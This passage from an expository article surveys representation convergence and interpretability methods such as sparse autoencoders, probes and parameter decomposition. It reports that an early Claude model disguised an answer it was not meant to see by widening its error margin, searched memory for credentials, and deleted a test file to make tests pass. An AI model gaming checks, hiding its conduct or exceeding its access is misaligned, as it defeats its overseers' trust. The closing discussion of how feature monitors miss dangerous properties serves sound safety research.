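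Researchers disagree about whether the overall geometry becomes more similar as models improve. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that wider networks get a higher CKA by chance, and that deeper ones offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. They corrected for both by shuffling the pairing of images and captions and measuring how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the neighbour score's correlation with language ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are close together, but not on the distances between them.

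Shi, Han and colleagues reply that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed a correlation of 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend had the same direction before and after correction, so global convergence remains an open question.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of distance by giving each shared neighbour less credit if its distance differed between the two models. When a difference of about 10% reduced the credit to 37%, the average score fell to 39% of its original level. With a rule ten times as strict, it fell to 6%. Both results are roughly what we would expect if the differences varied widely and averaged about 15%. The models' distances to shared neighbours are therefore fairly similar, even though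 a strict test makes the similarity seem negligible.

You et al. also found convergence in a global structure, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. This finding adds less than it seems to, because Shi, Han et al. found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour.

High scores don't always come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training. This is a strong reason not to treat raw CKA as a measure of shared knowledge. The result matters less for the neighbour scores between vision and language models, because those models have different inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but acknowledges no consensus on what the representations converge to.

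### From similar geometry to shared concepts

If two networks gave the same inner product for every pair of inputs, one network's vectors would be a rotation or reflection of the other's. Any direction that identified diamonds in one network would then have an exact counterpart in the other, which would be very useful. Sharing one or two neighbours out of ten is far from this exact agreement.

Even close agreement might not establish that two networks represent the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that, without a better account of what gives a representation its content, researchers risk mistaking spurious correlation for shared meaning. It recommends looking at how a system uses its representations in tasks. Huh and colleagues cite one such result, in which a single linear map from a vision model into a language model was enough for the language model to caption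 images and answer questions about them well. This is better evidence of shared content than matching neighbours, because the language model used the vision model's vectors.

Someone hopeful about ontology identification can accept most of the criticisms. Many human concepts are broad categories, and the structure that networks share most clearly is also broad. Wentworth argues that even an alien could recognise the pattern we call "tree", because examining one tree helps to predict others. If the concept of diamond is similarly useful, a good predictor would tend to represent it, whatever its internal code, and people would only have to find the representation. They could compare several networks to check that they have found the same concept in each.

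A sceptic can accept all this and still expect the search to fail in the cases that matter. Both "the diamond is in the vault" and "people believe that the diamond is in the vault" are useful for prediction, so good predictors may converge on both. If the two differ in one ordinary situation in 10,000, a test set of 1,024 examples has only about a one in ten chance of containing such a case. An AI that searches through unusual plans is much more likely to encounter one. Christiano and colleagues also think models may become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities. If so, agreement among today's networks would be a poor guide to those later models.

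Convergence therefore makes it more likely that an AI has the concept we want, but we can't use it to determine which of two closely related concepts we have found. To tell them apart, we need examples in which the camera is wrong, and people can label those only if they have some other way to find out what happened.

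## What each answer implies for interpretability

Ontology identification starts with a human concept and looks for its counterpart in a network. Interpretability researchers also work in reverse, taking a network apart and then trying to work out what the pieces mean. This doesn't require labelled examples, so it can find things nobody thought to look for. But every method of taking a network apart assumes something about the pieces, and the most popular one assumes they are separate features with one direction each.

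### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a larger network's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list. Researchers run the larger network on a lot of text, record its vector h at one layer for each token, and train the autoencoder to compute

z = σ(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The vector z holds one strength per feature, and the function σ sets most of these strengths to zero. Each column of D is a feature's direction, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

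loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (a penalty on active features)

where a larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. A version called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. For GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 numbers, a typical autoencoder has 16,384 features and uses 64 of them for each token. To label a feature, a person or a language model reads the texts on which it is most active.

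The autoencoder thus runs the standard model of superposition in reverse. It assumes that h is a sum of a few features from a fixed list, and training will produce such a list whether or not the network has one. If the assumption is right, we should expect four things:

- Autoencoders that start from different random weights find the same features.
- A longer list adds missing features and leaves the others alone.
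- The reconstruction leaves out little that the network uses.
- The features help with practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests.

### What a longer list changes

Longer lists contain new features, but they also split old ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2 autoencoders that had between 768 and 98,304 features. When they added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, features unlike any in the smaller one usually reduced its error, so its list had been incomplete. Features that resembled existing ones usually increased the error, because the autoencoder then represented the same information twice.

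Some of the near-duplicates come from *feature splitting*. In one case, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger autoencoder, including one for letters and one for digits. Splitting isn't always a fault. One broad feature is enough to tell whether a text is mathematical, but telling algebra from geometry requires finer ones.

A more serious problem is that the autoencoder's objective favours merging features that the network stores separately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, with perpendicular directions of length 1 for "blue" and "square". An autoencoder with six features represents a blue square using two of them, with a total strength of 2. An autoencoder with nine features can have one for each combination, so a single "blue square" feature gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. If the penalty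 is the sum of the strengths, the second autoencoder has the lower loss. But the separate directions would let the network handle new combinations of colour and shape, and the nine-feature autoencoder hides this more useful structure.

Leask and colleagues found signs that an autoencoder can merge several concepts into one feature. They trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and it broke a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The original features can therefore be divided further. The parts may not be the network's own units either, because the second autoencoder rests on the same assumption as the first.

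The same pressure causes *feature absorption*, in which a general feature stays off in some cases because a more specific feature covers them. For example, texts about Paris are also about France. If the "Paris" feature includes the direction for France, the autoencoder can leave the "France" feature off whenever "Paris" is on, which uses one fewer active feature. The "France" feature then looks like a reliable detector but misses texts about Paris. Merging and absorption both follow from the autoencoder's objective, so neither is evidence that the network lacks separate features. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind noted that a modified design called the Matryoshka autoencoder seemed to have reduced absorption substantially.

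### Do different seeds find the same features?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10%, the unstable features, reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off. An older design that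 penalises the sum of the feature strengths had almost no unstable features, but its reconstructions captured 83% to 86% of the variance in the vectors, compared with 89% for TopK.

Removing unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features still weren't arbitrary. Their individual directions changed from run to run, but together they spanned nearly the same subspace. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. There are many equally good ways to choose directions within a plane, and which ones an autoencoder learns depends on the random seed.

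Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, point out that curved representations would have the same effect, because short arcs can cover a circle in many ways. Some of the disagreement between seeds may therefore arise because the network stores a plane or a curve, while the autoencoder is designed to find a list of separate features. The artificial data show that this explanation is possible, but they don't show that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

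Stability is also a useful check on labels. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but automatically generated labels could still score well. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the concept it names.

### Good reconstructions with the wrong features

A low reconstruction error can be just as misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Because these data are combinations of a few active features, as the autoencoder assumes, any failure must come from the method.

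When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features, with one recovering 3 out of 3,200. TopK, the fourth, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

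This test is hard because the features are extremely crowded. By the earlier estimate for random directions, a simple readout of 20 active features out of 3,200 needs about 1,300 dimensions, and the test has only 100. Real networks may be easier to decompose. But TopK succeeded with equally common features, so the task was possible, and the other designs' explained-variance scores did not reveal that they had failed.

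Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders with partly random components on the language model Gemma 2 2B. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing what the network knows. The comparison is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it seems, because at least one of the partly random baselines could still learn a lot. Its feature directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting point. That is about 29 times the typical cosine between random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Still, if such an autoencoder gets nearly the same standard scores as a fully trained one, those scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

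### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues asked whether the features were useful even if imperfect. They trained detectors for harmful requests on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on other datasets and on new disguises. The new prompts included harmless ones that quoted harmful text, for example to ask for synonyms of its key words. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one.

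An ordinary linear probe on the network's vectors scored above 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. A detector that used about 20 features fitted them well but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a detector with few inputs should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

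The probe's success shows that the network contains the information and that a weighted sum can extract it. A probe that received only the autoencoder's reconstruction lost 0.04 to 0.05 of AUROC on the new prompts, so the autoencoder discards some of the information, which explains part of the method's failure. The rest is harder to attribute. The autoencoder may have learned the relevant features badly, or the network may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case even a perfect list of the network's features would not include one.

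*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. Autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. Smith's team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that some future form of autoencoder might be more useful than the current ones.

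These tests favour probes in one respect, because the researchers already had labels for what they were looking for. Autoencoders did better at revealing unexpected patterns. One of the best autoencoder features for telling Smith and colleagues' harmful prompts from their harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, and a probe could have exploited this flaw in the data without anyone noticing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could also expose such flaws.

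### Inside a frontier model

Some of the strongest results come from examining a model's behaviour after something has gone wrong. In its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes an early version that was told not to read certain database records. One of its searches was too broad and returned the answer to its task. The model submitted that answer and widened the stated margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. No worrying features were active during the search, which suggests that the model found the answer by accident. Features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features related to avoiding suspicion did so while the model chose the margin.

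Anthropic also tested whether such features affect behaviour. In another episode, Claude had been searching a computer's memory for login credentials. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made Claude refuse to continue, while weakening it made Claude pursue the task by ordinary means. Both changes reduced the search for credentials, so the feature clearly affected behaviour, but no one could have predicted the direction of the effect from its label.

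A third episode shows a gap in the autoencoder's list of features. Claude had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files, and it deleted a test file that its changes had broken. A separate tool describes activation vectors in words, and its descriptions mentioned grading at about 10% of the tokens. The autoencoder had an active feature for knowingly breaking rules, but none for graders. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder's list was too short. The other tool could also be wrong, but its descriptions mentioned grading at many tokens.

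In 2026, researchers still use sparse autoencoders on the most capable models, as one tool among several. The earlier hope that a large enough autoencoder would produce a complete and unique list of a network's concepts has little support.

### Scoring a decomposition by condensation

The theory of condensation offers another way to judge a list of features, by how much one must read to answer questions about the data. Kirchner (2026) computed this score for sparse autoencoders, random directions and principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most). Kirchner treated each feature as a yes-or-no concept, with "yes" meaning that its value was above some threshold, and defined its scope as the token positions it carried information about.

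The first dataset had eight tokens and seven planted yes-or-no concepts, each true 15% of the time. One concept affected all eight tokens, two each affected half of them, and four each affected one pair. The autoencoder achieved 86% of the ideal score, well ahead of the other methods. Its best threshold made each feature active 15% of the time, the same rate as the planted concepts. The autoencoder also led on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, but by a smaller margin. Its top feature there responded to "once upon a time there was a", which gives information about all eight words of an opening.

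Principal components did best on the third task. GPT-2 read five random words followed by a repeat of the first, so the correct next word was the second. The first word and its repeat share 5.6 bits of information, enough to identify one word out of 50. Kirchner allowed each method four yes-or-no concepts. Each of the autoencoder's concepts picked out a single word, such as "the first word is gym", and was true about 2% of the time. Four such concepts provide only 0.56 bits, because all four answers are "no" 92% of the time. Each principal component separated about a fifth of the words from the rest, and four independent splits like that would provide up to 2.9 bits.

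So the autoencoder did worse than principal components even though the variable was fully discrete. The autoencoder assumes many separate yes-or-no facts, each of them rare, which is a narrower assumption than discreteness. With 50 features it could have identified every word, but it would have represented one concept as fifty. The limit of four features therefore exaggerates its disadvantage but does not create it, and the lead of principal components shrank when Kirchner used a pool of 8 words.

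On random passages of web text, no method did noticeably better than storing each token separately. Kirchner suggests that token positions are the wrong way to divide such text, since the fifth word of a random passage has no fixed role. The experiment also did not test Eisenstat's agreement theorem, which would require comparing what two good decompositions, for example from different seeds, store at each scope. The results support using the score to rank methods, but they are not evidence that good decompositions agree.

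### Methods that assume less

If researchers know the process behind the data, they don't need a list of features. They can use belief-state regression instead. Shai and colleagues used it to find the fractal of Mess3 and, in 2026, the five separate beliefs behind 433 tokens. The method allows for a continuum of beliefs, but it can't yet be a general tool for language models because nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary text.

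Researchers searching for manifolds, which are curves and surfaces in activation space, start with less knowledge. Bhalla and colleagues examined how autoencoders represent known curves in Llama-3.1-8B. The autoencoders used many features per curve, each responding to one stretch of it, whereas a curve that fits in three dimensions would ideally take a fixed group of about three. On the curve for calendar years, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

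To find such groups without knowing the curve in advance, they recorded whether each feature i was on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1) and fitted the formula for the Ising model:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here hᵢ reflects how often feature i is active, and Jᵢⱼ reflects how strongly features i and j go together or exclude each other once the rest are taken into account. J is strongly negative for features that exclude each other, such as those for different days of the week, and positive for features that jointly span a plane. A large J of either sign suggests that the features belong to one object, even if their directions are not similar. The search recovered groups for temperature and colour, and an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call the search a workaround, because it depends on autoencoder features that often mix several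 things.

Parameter decomposition takes apart the network's weights instead of its activations. Early versions in 2025 worked mainly on toy networks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a new version to an entire language model, though a small one with 67 million weights. They write each weight matrix approximately as a sum of simple components,

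W ≈ Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ

where component i reads the direction vᵢ and writes the direction uᵢ. Training looks for components of which only a few are needed on any given input. It must also be possible to switch off the others in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage.

This last requirement discourages splitting one real component into several near-copies. If the method made ten near-copies and marked only one as needed on each input, leaving the other nine on would make the output far too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues raised the number of available components eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

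In the main decomposition, each token needed an average of 205 components out of about 10,000. Many components had clear roles, such as responding to "it" or to forms of "to be". Those in attention layers usually spread over several attention heads. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the components to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

The explanation is far from complete. With only the needed components switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level it had already reached after 8% to 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10% for an autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though the two models are too different for a close comparison. The decomposition also failed under a longer search for damaging combinations, which raised the divergence from the original model's predictions from 0.8 to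 25.

Parameter decomposition doesn't assume that activations are sums of features, but it does assume that the network uses a small share of its parts on each input. If a network is disorganized, a correct decomposition would show that. For example, in Kumar and colleagues' trained skull-drawing network, it should show several disconnected parts where a person would expect one rule for symmetry.

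### Choosing a method, and what a monitor could miss

No single method suits every kind of representation found so far.

| What the network stores | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Many rare yes-or-no facts | Sparse autoencoder | Can merge, split or omit facts |
| A property that people can label | Linear probe | Finds only what people look for |
| One variable with many values in a few dimensions | Principal components | Single directions may have no clear meaning |
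| A quantity along a curve | Manifold search | Still unreliable without a known curve |
| A belief about a known process | Belief-state regression | Needs the process |
| A reusable step of computation | Parameter decomposition | Incomplete, and tested on small models |

The answer matters most for a monitor that raises an alarm when certain features become active in a deployed AI. The dangerous property may be missing from its list of features, as awareness of graders seems to have been in Anthropic's autoencoder. A general feature may stay inactive because a more specific one has absorbed the case. Changing the context can move information into another subspace, as happened to the word grids when Matsutani and colleagues added examples to the prompt. Further training can also change a feature's causal effects, and Anthropic found that this often happened during the later stages of Claude's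 training.

A property may also be spread across so many readings that it barely changes any one of them, as with the French speaker's pattern. An alarm on a single reading would miss it, but it can still be obvious from a weighted sum of all the readings. If the monitor's designers have labelled examples, they can train a linear probe to learn the weights.

But a probe would not have drawn attention to the question marks in Smith and colleagues' data, because nobody had thought to look for them. Anyone monitoring a model therefore has reason to combine probes for known dangers with a broader search for unknown ones, and to check the part of each vector that the listed features don't reconstruct.
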